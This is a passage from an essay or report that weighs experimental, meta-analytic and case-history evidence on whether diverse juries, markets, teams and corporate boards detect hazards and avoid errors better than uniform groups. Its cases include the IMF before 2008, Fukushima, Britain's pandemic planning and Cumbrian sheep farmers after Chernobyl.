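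The argument from missing knowledge gives no reason to expect this result. If Black jurors had helped only by supplying what white jurors didn't know, the white jurors' own accuracy should have been the same in both kinds of jury. Some of the change also came before any discussion. In the private verdicts, 50.5% of white jurors in all-white juries voted guilty, compared with 33.8% of those in mixed juries, who had seen the other members but had not yet talked about the case with them.

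A jury's racial mix also affected how members responded when someone mentioned racism. Somebody brought it up in five of the all-white juries, and each time another member objected that it was irrelevant. Members raised that objection in only two of the nine mixed juries where racism came up.

Sommers suggests that sitting with Black jurors reminded white jurors to guard against prejudice, or made them expect to have to justify their views, but he measured neither directly. A lower rate of guilty votes also doesn't show better judgement, since nobody could check the verdicts against the truth. In The Brown Daily Herald's *Diversity leads to more thorough group decision making, study finds* (2006), the psychologist Joachim Krueger objected that Sommers made too much of the deliberations when the final outcomes did not differ. But only one of the 29 juries convicted, so the experiment had little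 chance of revealing a difference in verdicts. A hazard panel would value fewer factual errors even if its final decision were the same.

### Later jury experiments

Hakstian, Evett and colleagues (2022), in *Racial diversity and group decision‐making in a mock jury experiment*, used a similar design and got a different result. They showed a civil lawsuit about racial discrimination in a shop to 30 juries, half with two Black members and half with none. The juries with Black members did not deliberate longer or consider more facts, but they were more likely to find for the plaintiff and awarded more money.

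The subject of the trial might explain this, since a discrimination case makes everyone think about race and may put white jurors on their guard whatever the jury's racial makeup. But Sommers had half of his juries answer questions about racism before the video, and racial diversity made about as much difference among those juries as among the others.

Small samples are at least as good an explanation. A study with fifteen juries of each kind has only about a one in four chance of detecting a real difference of half a standard deviation (a measure of how much juries of the same kind vary). An observed difference must be about three-quarters of a standard deviation to count as significant, so studies of this size miss many real effects and tend to exaggerate those they find. Sommers's difference in facts was about 0.8 standard deviations, which is barely significant. His difference in false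 statements was about 1.2, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Amanda Bergold and Margaret Kovera (2022) used more people and varied the strength of the evidence. Bergold describes their work on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. In the first of two experiments, 433 Black and white adults deliberated in juries of four to seven on either a stronger or a weaker case. Members of mixed juries reasoned at a higher level. For example, they more often analysed a discrepancy in the evidence instead of just repeating a detail. But mixed juries were no better at telling a strong case from a weak one. Both kinds of jury reached verdicts that fitted the evidence, which left little room for improvement, so a harder case might have given a different result.

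Bergold's 2017 dissertation, *Diversity's Impact on the Quality of Deliberations*, which has the same title as the later article, reports that minority jurors also made more high-quality contributions in mixed juries. White people's fear of looking racist cannot explain that. In the second experiment, 329 students played a game with Monopoly money that temporarily made some of them feel richer and more powerful than others. Juries that mixed the two kinds of player reasoned better than uniform ones, so the benefit apparently does not require a racial difference, or even one that matters outside the laboratory.

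Another way to test whether concern about prejudice explains the effect is to vary the defendant's race, as Peter-Hagene (2019) did. Two members of each six-person jury worked for the experimenter and were either both white or both Black. If white jurors are guarding against prejudice, being on a racially mixed jury should change their behavior mainly when the defendant is Black. It should also do so when the defendant is white if they just expect more disagreement. Peter-Hagene also measured mental fatigue, because earlier research suggested that interactions between people of different races can be tiring.

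In a much larger experiment, *The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues analysed 2,694 people in 449 mock juries that had to set punitive damages against companies. The number of people of colour on a jury affected its members' private opinions. But the researchers warn in *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?*, on the JOP Blog, that such changes in opinion may not easily change a group's decisions. Punitive damages also have no correct amount, so the changed opinions were not necessarily more accurate.

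### Trading for real money

In a jury room, it is hard to separate the effect of being in a mixed group from the effect of what people say. Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues (2014) avoided this problem in *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles* by testing groups whose members could not talk while they worked. They randomly assigned 180 people to 30 six-person markets, 16 ethnically uniform and 14 mixed. In Southeast Asia, they recruited Chinese, Malay and Indian participants trained in business or finance. They then repeated the experiment in North America with white, Latino and African-American traders.

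Participants sat together in a waiting room, where they could see one another, and then went to separate cubicles. Each received all the information needed to calculate what the stocks were worth, and priced them in ten practice scenarios. They then traded for real money over ten rounds. Everyone saw every offer and sale on a screen, but not who had made them.

In these markets, a share typically pays a dividend each round and is worthless after the last. If the average dividend is 10 cents, a share with five rounds left is worth 50 cents. Someone who pays 80 cents has either miscalculated or hopes to resell it for more. When many traders do this, prices rise far above the true value and later crash.

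Levine and colleagues scored each market on how closely its prices followed the true values. Mixed markets scored 58% higher, with a gap of about 30 percentage points at both sites. In uniform markets, traders were more likely to accept offers, especially offers above the true value, and prices fell further when bubbles burst. Traders' errors were also more correlated in uniform markets, but this evidence is weaker. Levine and colleagues call the difference significant, although its p-value was close to 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

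Practice scenarios before trading showed no significant difference in skill between people in the mixed and uniform markets. During trading, accuracy rose in the mixed markets and fell in the uniform ones. Evan Apfelbaum, one of the researchers, says in MIT's press release, *Ethnic diversity reduces risk of market bubbles*, that the fall in uniform markets was the more prominent effect. Apfelbaum, Phillips and Richeson argue more generally in *Should We Be Explaining the Effects of Homogeneity?* that researchers usually attribute any difference between mixed and uniform groups to diversity alone. But a uniform group isn't a neutral baseline. In the trading experiment, people surrounded by members of their own ethnic group often priced stocks less accurately than they had when working alone.

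Traders could still learn from one another because, as Steel and colleagues point out, each bid conveyed its maker's estimate, which others could combine with their own. But all traders had received the same facts, so minority traders had no special information to share. *Hidden figures* stresses that traders knew whether their market was mixed but not who had made which offer, so nobody could discount an offer because of who made it.

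In the blog post *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, finance professor Varma (2014) accepts the theory but not the experiment's evidence for it. Every uniform market consisted of the locally dominant ethnic group, and every mixed market included at least one person from a minority, so the experiment cannot distinguish the effect of diversity from the effect of having minority traders. Varma suspects that minority members who train in finance may be exceptionally able. He also notes that uniform markets in Southeast Asia did better than mixed ones in North America, so differences between groups of traders may be large. A better experiment would have included markets made up entirely of minority traders.

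The practice scenarios partly answer the point about ability, since traders in the mixed markets would have scored higher on them if minority traders had been much better at pricing. But the scenarios did not test caution or patience under pressure, which may matter more during a bubble. The same objection applies in part to Sommers's study, which had no all-Black juries. But the white jurors' accuracy differed between the two kinds of jury, which unusually able Black jurors would not by themselves explain.

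### Newcomers and conformity

Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale (2009) studied what happens when an outsider joins a group that has already formed. Three people from the same social group began work on a problem, and a fourth joined them about five minutes later. According to the Kellogg School of Management (2009), where Phillips taught, teams were more likely to solve the problem when the newcomer was a social outsider, though the newcomers' ideas did not account for the gain.

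Liljenquist, Williams Phillips and Neale (2003) propose an explanation in *The Pain is Worth the Gain*, an early version of the paper. Existing members who found that a newcomer from their own group agreed with them felt reassured but performed worse than those who disagreed with the newcomer. Members who found that an outsider agreed with them felt less reassured but performed well. Siding with an outsider against one's friends is uncomfortable, and Liljenquist and colleagues argue that this discomfort made people concentrate on the task.

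Groups with an outsider were also less confident in their answers and thought they had worked together less effectively, even though they did better. A manager who judged the groups by members' opinions of the meeting would have preferred the less accurate ones.

An outsider's presence may not be enough when success depends on something only the outsider knows. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, describes a study of 370 three-person teams that Sydney Phlegar and colleagues published in June 2026. Two members chatted for five minutes before a third joined them, and only this late arrival made the third an outsider. The team then chose one of four applicants for a pilot's job. When an original member held the key information, 28.7% of teams chose the right applicant. When the newcomer held it, only 15% did, below the 25% expected from guessing.

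*Mere Membership in Racially Diverse Groups Reduces Conformity* (Gaither, Apfelbaum and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people in racially mixed groups are less willing to follow a majority that is wrong. The study adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with others who claimed that lines of different lengths were equal. White participants joined three people who were secretly working for the researchers and who routinely recommended clearly inferior college applicants. Participants conformed significantly less in racially mixed groups than in all-white ones, and a second study, conducted online, found the same result. The other members followed a script and recommended the wrong applicants in both kinds of group, so their knowledge could not have caused the difference.

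A racially mixed group may also give some members of the racial majority more room to speak. Toosi, Sommers and Ambady found in *Getting a Word in Group-wise* that white men spoke significantly more than white women in all-white groups, but that white men and women spoke for equal amounts of time in racially mixed groups.

### From known answers to unknown hazards

A hazard panel has to check the claims it is given and think of dangers nobody has listed. These experiments mostly test checking. The jurors had just watched the evidence, the traders could calculate the true price, and Gaither's participants had to reject an obviously worse applicant. The results therefore apply best to tasks such as checking whether a safety report quotes its toxicity data correctly.

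One measure in Sommers's study resembles a search for risks that nobody has listed. Coders counted how often jurors mentioned evidence that the trial should have included but didn't, such as fingerprints. Mixed juries named 1.9 such items on average and all-white juries 1.1, a difference just short of statistical significance. On average, white jurors named about twice as many in mixed juries as in all-white ones. This is encouraging, but the difference between juries is less than one item. Most people also know roughly what evidence to expect at a trial, while nobody has a comparable list for an unprecedented catastrophe.

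Greater scepticism may also have a drawback that most of these experiments could not reveal. In the markets, the typical mistake was to pay too much, so refusing more offers improved accuracy. In Gaither's groups, resisting the majority was right whenever it backed the inferior applicant. But a hazard panel's majority is sometimes right. Members who are harder to convince will reject more false reassurances, but they may also reject more true warnings, especially strange ones. Bergold and Kovera's first experiment comes closest to testing this. A jury with better judgement should convict more often on strong evidence and less often on weak evidence, and mixed juries showed no advantage in this respect.

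Most of these groups were also made up of strangers who worked together briefly, for up to an hour in Sommers's study. Members of a permanent panel soon learn what their colleagues think, and may stop expecting disagreement from someone just because that person looks different. Sommers cites research in which the friction in mixed groups faded as members got used to one another. If friction makes people careful, they may become somewhat less careful as it fades. This could not be seen in short experiments, but it might be in studies of working teams.

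The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could tell that the less confident groups were more accurate. A panel on unprecedented dangers has no correct answers to check against. If its members rely on how confident they feel, they may conclude that adding an outsider has made the panel worse, even when it has made the panel more accurate.

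## Do diverse teams do better outside the laboratory?

Diverse teams at work do better than uniform ones on average, but the difference is too small for anyone inside a company to notice. Researchers have spent decades comparing the diversity of such teams with their performance. Colleagues may stay together for years, unlike the strangers in the jury and market experiments.

Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) pooled 2,638 of these comparisons from 615 reports in a meta-analysis, *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*. A journal accepted their plan before they began collecting data, which made it harder to adjust the method to suit the results. They searched in thirteen languages, included unpublished dissertations and left out most studies of students. Nearly half of the studies they found were about management teams.

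Each result is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive correlation means that more diverse teams tended to perform better, and zero means that performance neither rose nor fell with diversity. In the table, job-related diversity means differences in members' roles and in how long they have worked for the organisation.

| Kind of diversity | Average correlation with performance | Range containing about 80% of true correlations |
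|---|---|---|
| All kinds | .024 | −.167 to .215 |
| Demographic | .014 | −.178 to .205 |
| Cognitive | .020 | −.171 to .212 |
| Job-related | .042 | −.150 to .233 |

All four averages are statistically significant, but with this much data even a trivial effect can be. Wallrich and colleagues had decided in advance that an average below .1 would be too small to matter, and all four are clearly below that. A correlation of .024 means that diversity accounts for about 0.06% of the variation in performance. Of two teams picked at random, the more diverse one would perform better about 50.8% of the time, assuming that diversity and performance both follow a bell curve. With a correlation of .1, it would do so 53.2% of the time.

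Most of the eleven earlier meta-analyses that Wallrich and colleagues list also found average effects near zero. Several found a slightly negative average for demographic diversity and a slightly positive one for job-related diversity. One of the eleven, by Bell and colleagues in 2011, found that gender and ethnic diversity was associated with worse performance in field studies but made no difference in laboratory studies. In Wallrich and colleagues' 2024 data, results from experiments and field studies did not differ significantly.

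The average is near zero, but the range in the last column suggests that diversity helps some teams and harms others. That range matters more to a manager than the average does. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, about 30% of them are above .1 and about 20% are below −.1. At the top of the range, the more diverse of two teams would do better about 57% of the time, and at the bottom about 45%.

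Wallrich and colleagues attribute 91.7% of the variation in results to differences between the effects studied and only 1.7% to differences between the samples of teams. So whether diverse teams do better seems to depend heavily on which trait researchers compare with which measure of success, even within one set of companies.

### When diversity helped more

The correlation was higher for research and development teams than for other teams (.058 against .020), and for outcomes involving creativity or innovation than for other outcomes (.056 against .020). A panel looking for hazards probably resembles a research team more than an assembly line, so the higher figures are more relevant. But even at .058, the more diverse of two teams would perform better only 51.8% of the time.

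Diverse teams also did better on complex tasks, but only when the diversity was cognitive or job-related. None of these settings made demographic diversity more useful. This is roughly what the argument from missing knowledge implies, because people with different degrees or jobs are more likely to know different things about a technical problem than people of different ages.

The experiments left open whether the benefits fade as members get used to one another. Wallrich and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how long a team had existed and how well diversity predicted its performance. Diversity predicted performance better in countries with low power distance, where people are less willing to accept large inequalities of authority. They infer that sharing authority makes it easier for unusual perspectives to emerge. That is plausible, but they had data on national culture,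 not on how each team made decisions.

They had also planned to test psychological safety, which is whether members feel able to speak without being punished for it, and whether the organisation valued diversity. Too few studies reported either. These conditions bear on two links in the five-link chain set out at the start, whether people speak up and whether the others listen. Researchers therefore know little about how much diversity helps in working teams where people do speak up and the others listen.

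### What the studies measured

Most of the effects in the table's "cognitive" row are for level of education (32%) or degree subject (28%), and the rest include personality and values. Education is a poor proxy for cognitive diversity in Hong and Page's sense, since two engineers' degrees may not show whether they search for answers in the same way. Differences in members' jobs might be a better proxy, but Wallrich and colleagues count those as job-related diversity. Diversity of values, the nearest thing in the data to viewpoint diversity, had no significant relationship with performance.

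The demographic row mostly covers gender (38%) and age (35%). Race and ethnicity make up only 9%, so the review is a weak guide to the effects of racial and ethnic diversity, which the jury and market experiments varied.

The average for demographic diversity may also be too high. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that only about 32% of the expected significant negative results had been published, with a plausible range of 13% to 73%. They think the missing results have a limited effect on the average, because most correlations were not significant in either direction. Still, the average is only .014, so a small correction could bring it to zero. When they removed papers with apparent reporting errors, the average was no longer statistically significant.

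Nearly all the studies looked for a straight-line relationship between diversity and performance. If some diversity helps and a lot hurts, the two effects could average out to almost nothing. Of the 534 English-language reports, 33 tested for a curve, and only one of those properly checked whether performance fell beyond a certain level of diversity.

The data are also mostly correlations from teams that were not randomly assigned. Wallrich and colleagues argue that the lack of a substantial correlation is still informative, since a strong effect should produce one. This is usually true, but not if organisations give their hardest problems to their most diverse teams.

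### Information and division

Wallrich said in Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive* that he was not surprised by the small average effect, because the good and bad effects of diversity cancel each other out. According to the usual version of this explanation, the categorization-elaboration model, a diverse team has more information to share and examine, but its members also sort one another into "us" and "them", which makes them less willing to share and listen.

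Suppose an outsider brings five useful facts to a safety team, but the resulting tension leads other members to keep five facts to themselves. The team has no more facts than before, so a study that measured only its results would find that the outsider made no difference. A manager who eased the tension could keep the outsider's facts and recover the others, which would not be possible if diversity had neither added facts nor caused members to withhold them.

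Traylor, Dinh and colleagues tested both halves of the model in *It's about the process, not the product*, a meta-analysis of 406 effects from 38,304 teams. They found more social division in demographically diverse teams, the harm the model predicts, but no support for a relationship between demographic diversity and information sharing, the predicted benefit.

Wallrich and colleagues list an earlier meta-analysis with similar results for differences in personality, values and culture. In it, Triana and colleagues (2021) found that teams diverse in these respects had somewhat more conflict (a correlation of .14) but performed no worse (−.01). Some benefit of diversity may have offset the conflict, or that much conflict may do little harm to performance. We can't tell which from these averages.

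### Claims about profit

Companies and journalists often cite much larger benefits. One popular claim is that diverse teams make better decisions 87% of the time. According to Persuasion, the figure comes from a start-up called Cloverpop, which compared diverse teams with individuals. Uniform teams might also have made better decisions than individuals.

The consulting firm McKinsey has reported in several studies since 2015 that companies with more ethnically diverse executives tend to be more profitable. McKinsey chose its own sets of large companies from around the world. In 2024 the accounting researchers Jeremiah Green and John Hand repeated the tests on the S&P 500, a public list of large American companies, and found no significant relationship between executives' racial and ethnic diversity and profit margins, sales growth or returns to shareholders. They also objected that McKinsey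 had compared diversity with profits from earlier years. Even a real correlation might therefore mean only that profitable companies go on to hire more diverse executives.

Green and Hand studied different companies from McKinsey, so they did not show that McKinsey's figures were wrong for its own sample. But their result fits the wider evidence. Across studies that compared the diversity of top management teams with companies' financial results, Wallrich and colleagues found an average correlation of .011, which was not statistically significant.

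### Is average performance the right thing to measure?

A team that rarely meets a serious hazard could be much better than others at catching one without this showing up in its average results. Suppose that each year 1% of companies have a hidden defect that will ruin them unless the board catches it. Uniform boards catch a quarter of these defects and mixed boards catch half, and half of all companies have mixed boards. Then 0.75% of the companies with uniform boards fail each year, compared with 0.5% of the others. Mixed boards have prevented a third of the failures, yet the correlation between having a mixed board and surviving is only about .016. (The numbers are invented.)

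That is about the size of the average for demographic diversity. The example shows only that someone who wants to know about hazards has to measure how teams deal with them. It doesn't show that the real average hides a benefit of this kind, and the average could equally hide a harm.

Performance figures can even get worse when a manager catches a risk. Stopping production because of a fault reduces that quarter's output, and the accounts don't show the accident that was avoided.

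### Recalls of medical products

Research on product recalls is more relevant to the question. In *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*, Wowak, Ball and colleagues (2021) examined 4,271 recalls by 92 American-listed medical companies between 2002 and 2013. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates these products, sorts recalls by severity, from life-threatening defects down to problems such as misprinted labels.

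In *Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety*, Post, Ketchen and colleagues (2020) report that companies with at least two women on their boards recalled life-threatening products almost a month sooner than those with all-male boards. Having only one woman on the board made no difference to speed. But boards with at least one woman announced 120% more of the least serious recalls. Executives had told the researchers in confidence that companies can skip these recalls because the defects are easy to hide from regulators.

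Those figures compare boards with and without women. Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the study gives the effect of more typical differences. When the share of women on a board rose by one standard deviation, the most serious recalls came 16 days sooner and minor recalls rose by 30%, or about three per company over the whole period.

The study is better than a simple comparison of companies because it follows each company over time. If a company had always been careful and had always had women on its board, that would not affect the result. But a company might start appointing women just as it hires a more cautious chief executive or recovers from a scandal, and the effects of those changes would be wrongly attributed to the women. Wowak and colleagues ran several further checks, including one for whether recalls affect who joins the board. These checks make such explanations less likely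 but don't rule them out.

Post and colleagues say they don't know why the recalls changed. Women directors may be more risk-averse or more inclined to follow rules, or the men may become more cautious when women join them. In *Dangerous products recalled faster when women are on the board*, Post, Wowak and colleagues (2022) later add that medical products often have worse side effects for women, so the danger may be more vivid to women directors. This last idea resembles the epistemic advantage thesis, while a change in the men would be a case of a mixed group making everyone more careful.

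The data also cannot separate the effect of a mixed board from the effect of having more women. Women held 14% of seats on average and never more than 45%, so adding a woman almost always made a board more balanced. Varma raised the same problem about minority traders in the market experiment.

The researchers measured speed by counting the days between a company's first learning of a defect and its recall. Somebody at the company had therefore already noticed the danger, as the scientists at Los Alamos had in 1945, and the difference was in how quickly the company acted on it. This is good evidence that the makeup of a board may affect how much weight a known hazard gets, but not that mixed boards notice hazards that others miss.

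### Boards and share prices

Finance researchers have looked at risk more broadly, usually by measuring volatility, which is how much a company's share price swings. Volatility is a poor measure of how well a board detects hazards. A cautious board can keep the share price steady by borrowing less, and the price may stay steady until a hazard nobody foresaw causes damage.

Bernile, Bhagwat and Yonker (2016), in *Board Diversity, Firm Risk, and Corporate Policies*, scored the boards of large American companies from 1996 to 2014 on an index of six traits: gender, age, ethnicity, and directors' colleges, financial expertise and experience on other boards. In a simple comparison with controls, companies whose boards were one standard deviation more diverse had annual volatility 0.80 percentage points lower.

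Companies choose their directors, so steady companies might be the ones that choose more diverse boards. Bernile and colleagues used airline routes to address this problem. People are more likely to join a distant board if they can fly there nonstop, so companies with nonstop flights to places with a varied pool of potential directors tend to have more diverse boards. Those flights presumably have nothing to do with how cautious a company is. Using only the differences in diversity that the flights predicted, they estimated that one standard deviation more diversity lowers volatility by 24 percentage points.

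That is thirty times the simple estimate, and about as large as the standard deviation of volatility across all the companies. Bernile and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because riskier companies choose diverse boards to reduce their volatility, which would hide most of the benefit in a simple comparison. The method may also have exaggerated the effect, so its direction is more believable than its size. The method is reliable only if flights strongly predict board diversity, and the t-statistic, which measures how clearly they do, was only 2.8. With a single predictor of this kind, researchers usually want the square of that number to be at least 10, and here it is about 7.8. Bernile and colleagues report a test statistic above 10 but do not explain the difference.

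In their 2018 summary, Bernile and colleagues report that diverse boards spent more on research and got more patents for the money, so they were not cautious about everything. They also found that diversity steadied companies less when markets were volatile, and suggest that uniform boards can react faster. Reacting more slowly would matter little to a panel that has months to think about a hazard, but it might harm one that has to respond to an outbreak.

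Other researchers find no effect of gender diversity on risk. *Women on board* (Sila, Gonzalez and Hagendorff, 2016) studied American companies from 1996 to 2010 with a model that allowed for past risk influencing who joined the board. It found no evidence that women directors changed any of its measures of share-price risk. Companies with more women directors did have steadier share prices, but Sila and colleagues attribute this to lasting differences between companies. For example, a company that takes social responsibility seriously might both attract women directors and run fewer risks. This doesn't strictly contradict Bernile and colleagues, who found that no single trait explained their result. But they cite other studies in which companies with ethnically diverse boards had more volatile performance, and banks with more women directors took more risk.

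A law that changes boards gives better evidence, because companies have less choice about whom to appoint. Shakeel and Khawaja, in *Gender diversity in corporate boards and firm risk-taking*, studied Pakistani companies after the Companies Act of 2017, when more women joined boards. Borrowing and earnings volatility fell significantly, but company-specific share-price volatility did not. Companies may also have changed in other ways after 2017, and a board can borrow less out of caution without having noticed any new danger.

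## Which hazards have uniform expert groups missed, and was uniformity the cause?

Catastrophes are too rare to show up in most studies of teams, so people who argue that uniform groups have blind spots often cite case histories. After a financial crash or a nuclear accident, investigators may conclude that the people in charge all thought alike. But a uniform group can miss a hazard for reasons that have nothing to do with its uniformity. A case is good evidence only if it passes four tests:

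- *Knowable*: people could have identified the hazard at the time, with the information they had.
- *Shared trait*: the members had something in common, such as their training, that would make this particular hazard hard to notice or easy to dismiss.
- *Outside witness*: someone without that trait saw the hazard before it did its harm.
- *No simpler cause*: incentives, secrecy or something equally ordinary does not explain the miss just as well.

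If nobody could have known of the hazard, different members wouldn't have helped. If people without the group's shared trait missed it too, the trait probably made no difference. And if members risked their careers by raising the alarm, newcomers facing the same risk would probably have kept quiet.

### The IMF before the 2008 crisis

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments and is supposed to warn them of economic dangers. It recruits from all over the world, and *Crisis Prevention and Management* reports that it employs more than a thousand economists. Yet between 2004 and 2007 the IMF expressed confidence in the largest banks and played down the risks of housing booms and new financial products. According to VoxEU, even after American house prices began to fall, the IMF expected no repercussions for the financial system.

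The fullest account of this failure is the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). The evaluators concluded that a lack of data was not a core reason for it. Staff had figures on credit growth and household debt but ignored or misread them. In April 2008 the IMF estimated the financial sector's losses without access to any more data, so the hazard was knowable, at least in outline.

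The staff were also, in the evaluators' words, "a cohesive group of macroeconomists" who believed that market discipline would keep financial institutions out of serious trouble. The models they most respected represented money and asset markets only crudely. Economists, wherever they grew up, will find it difficult to see how a bank failure could bring down an economy if they rely on a model with hardly any banks in it. The IMF had a thousand such economists, so another would have added practically nothing, like the tenth member of the panel of reviewers with shared training.

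Outside analysts did write about the growing risks in financial markets, but IMF reports rarely mentioned their work. The evaluators think this was probably due to an insular culture rather than ignorance of the work. The IMF also employed financial specialists, whose skills the macroeconomists undervalued. Its regular report on global financial stability described some of the risks, but almost half of survey respondents in the departments that monitor individual countries said they seldom or never used it.

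The best-known warning came from Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's own chief economist. In August 2005 he told a meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that financial innovation might have made the world riskier. He argued that bankers' pay encouraged them to take risks that usually brought a profit but occasionally caused a very large loss. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, told the meeting that the basic premise of Rajan's paper was, in his view, largely misguided.

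Rajan's case could support either side, depending on which trait the group is said to share. Like many of his colleagues, he had a doctorate from an American university, so if the trait was training in economics, he shared it and saw the danger anyway. But he specialised in banking and finance, so if the trait was training in macroeconomics, he was an outsider. An investigator who chooses the trait after the event can nearly always find one that the person who gave the warning lacked. A fair test needs a trait that could plausibly hide the hazard, and training in macroeconomics fits that description fairly well, unlike nationality.

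The case is weakest on the last test, because many staff had reasons to keep quiet. Several senior staff told the evaluators that expressing strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career". Others felt they could not criticise the governments that held the largest shares in the IMF. Some of those governments pressed staff to tone down critical messages, and governments occasionally asked the IMF to replace members of the team assessing their country.

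The IMF did raise the alarm in some emerging economies, where it had less data. If the economists' training had been the whole problem, they should have missed dangers there too. Either deference to rich countries' governments or a sincere belief that those countries had safer banks would explain the difference, and the evaluators found evidence of both. They admit that their judgement of which causes mattered most is subjective.

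More financial specialists on the teams that visited London and Washington would probably have helped, but only if they had felt free to speak. In their reply to the evaluation, IMF staff listed new research on the links between finance and the wider economy, and said the larger challenge was to get such work into frank discussions with governments (IMF 2011).

### Fukushima and the appeal to national culture

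In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), which concluded that the accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented" (quoted in Banks, *The Fukushima accident*).

Evidence from before the disaster also supports that conclusion. In 2008 engineers working for TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike the site. The company had prepared for one of 5.7 metres. Managers treated the new figure as provisional and asked for more research. They had not built higher defences by 2011, when the water rose to about 15 metres. As with the dust from the 1945 nuclear test, insiders had put the danger in writing, but their superiors did not respond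 adequately.

The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the disaster "made in Japan". In his foreword to the English version of the report, he blamed it on habits such as obedience, reluctance to question authority and insularity, and said that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same. If he was right, the shared trait that mattered was nationality, and TEPCO and its regulator should have included more foreigners.

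Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist who studies Japan, objected that if culture explains what people do, nobody has to take responsibility for it. This is a good objection, and blaming culture also doesn't fit the facts, because other Japanese people behaved differently. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the centre of the earthquake, but another Japanese company had built it on higher ground because of the danger of tsunamis, and its reactors shut down safely. The seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi, who later sat on the commission, had been warning since the 1990s that an earthquake could cause a nuclear disaster.

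A better candidate for the shared trait is membership of the close circle of company managers, regulators and sympathetic academics who ran the Japanese nuclear industry. Ishibashi was outside that circle. But its members shared an interest as well as an outlook, since stricter rules would have cost TEPCO money and embarrassed the officials who had declared the plants safe. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports the commission's finding of "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve TEPCO, the company it was supposed to control. That explains the failure without assuming that similar thinking played a part. A regulator with a varied staff could also be captured if the staff depended on TEPCO for information and on the industry for their next jobs.

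### Britain's plan for an influenza pandemic

When Covid-19 reached Britain in early 2020, the government's main pandemic plan dated from 2011 and was for influenza. Hallett (2024) found serious flaws in this preparation in *Module 1 Report*, the first report of the public inquiry. According to a summary by the barristers' chambers Serjeants' Inn, *The Covid Inquiry has published its first in a series of reports* (2024), the inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic because it had prepared only for influenza.

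Officials knew about this type of virus, though they could not have predicted this particular one. Two other coronaviruses had caused the SARS outbreak of 2003 and the MERS outbreaks after 2012, and British health officials had rehearsed their response to MERS in 2016. The government's 2017 register of national risks listed new infectious diseases separately from influenza, but its estimate that an outbreak might kill up to 100 people in Britain was far too low.

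The trait the planners shared is harder to identify. They worked from the same plan and the same history, in which influenza had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, while SARS had killed fewer than 1,000 people worldwide. Given that record, they were right to expect influenza but wrong to plan for so little else. South Korea had better plans for a coronavirus after suffering a serious MERS outbreak in 2015. This suggests that recent experience mattered, and even a uniform team of South Korean epidemiologists would have had that experience.

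Civil Service World reports that David Cameron, George Osborne and Oliver Letwin, all senior members of the government in the early 2010s, mentioned groupthink as part of the problem, while other former senior figures did not. Groupthink is a convenient explanation for former ministers because it spreads the blame across everyone involved. Critics of the same government pointed to its spending cuts instead.

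The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) also found that too many bodies shared responsibility for emergencies. Its main recommendations were a much simpler system, a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and a single independent body in charge of preparedness. It also recommended red teams, groups of outsiders assigned to challenge the official plans. These remedies are mostly procedural, which is consistent with procedural failures explaining at least as much as similarity among the planners.

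### Cumbrian sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, and other upland areas. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, reports that government scientists soon found lamb with 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, when the limit was 1,000. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the worst-affected areas for three weeks, and in July it extended the ban indefinitely. The restrictions initially covered more than 9,000 farms and 4 million sheep. The last restrictions ended in June 2012.

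The scientists expected a short ban for two reasons. A lamb's body gets rid of half its caesium about every twelve days, so a lamb that started at 1,500 and ate clean grass would fall below the limit in a week. They also expected the grass to become clean, because in earlier research caesium had bound to soil particles, where roots could not take it up. But that research was on lowland clay. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, the caesium stayed mobile, passed back into the grass and contaminated the lambs again.

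The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers at length, and his paper *Misunderstood misunderstanding* describes several things that they knew and the scientists did not. For example, to test bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, government scientists spread different amounts of it on separate plots, fenced sheep into each one and planned to compare the animals' contamination. The farmers pointed out that these sheep were used to roaming open hills and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiments. The scientists went ahead, then quietly abandoned the experiments for the reasons the farmers had given.

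Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. Hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer said the extra sheep would reduce it to "a desert in days". Without that grass, the breeding ewes would suffer and the farmer would lose part of the next year's lambs. One official suggested feeding the sheep straw, and the farmers wondered whether he knew anything about sheep.

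The farmers understood the harm that official advice would do to their flocks, but Wynne does not report that they predicted how caesium would behave in peat, though popular retellings sometimes say they did. Ecologists may have predicted it. Some told Wynne afterwards that they had known and had warned the government, but that officials who thought mainly in terms of physics ignored them. If so, the government needed a different kind of scientist to predict the contamination, and farmers to work out what to do about it.

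Many of the farmers also suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nuclear complex on the nearby coast where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists replied that they could tell the sources apart by comparing a slow-decaying form of caesium with a much faster-decaying one. The ratio of slow to fast was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one in old material from Sellafield. On this basis they confidently blamed Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half the caesium came from there, and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were therefore right that some of the contamination was older, but this did not show that Sellafield was the main source.

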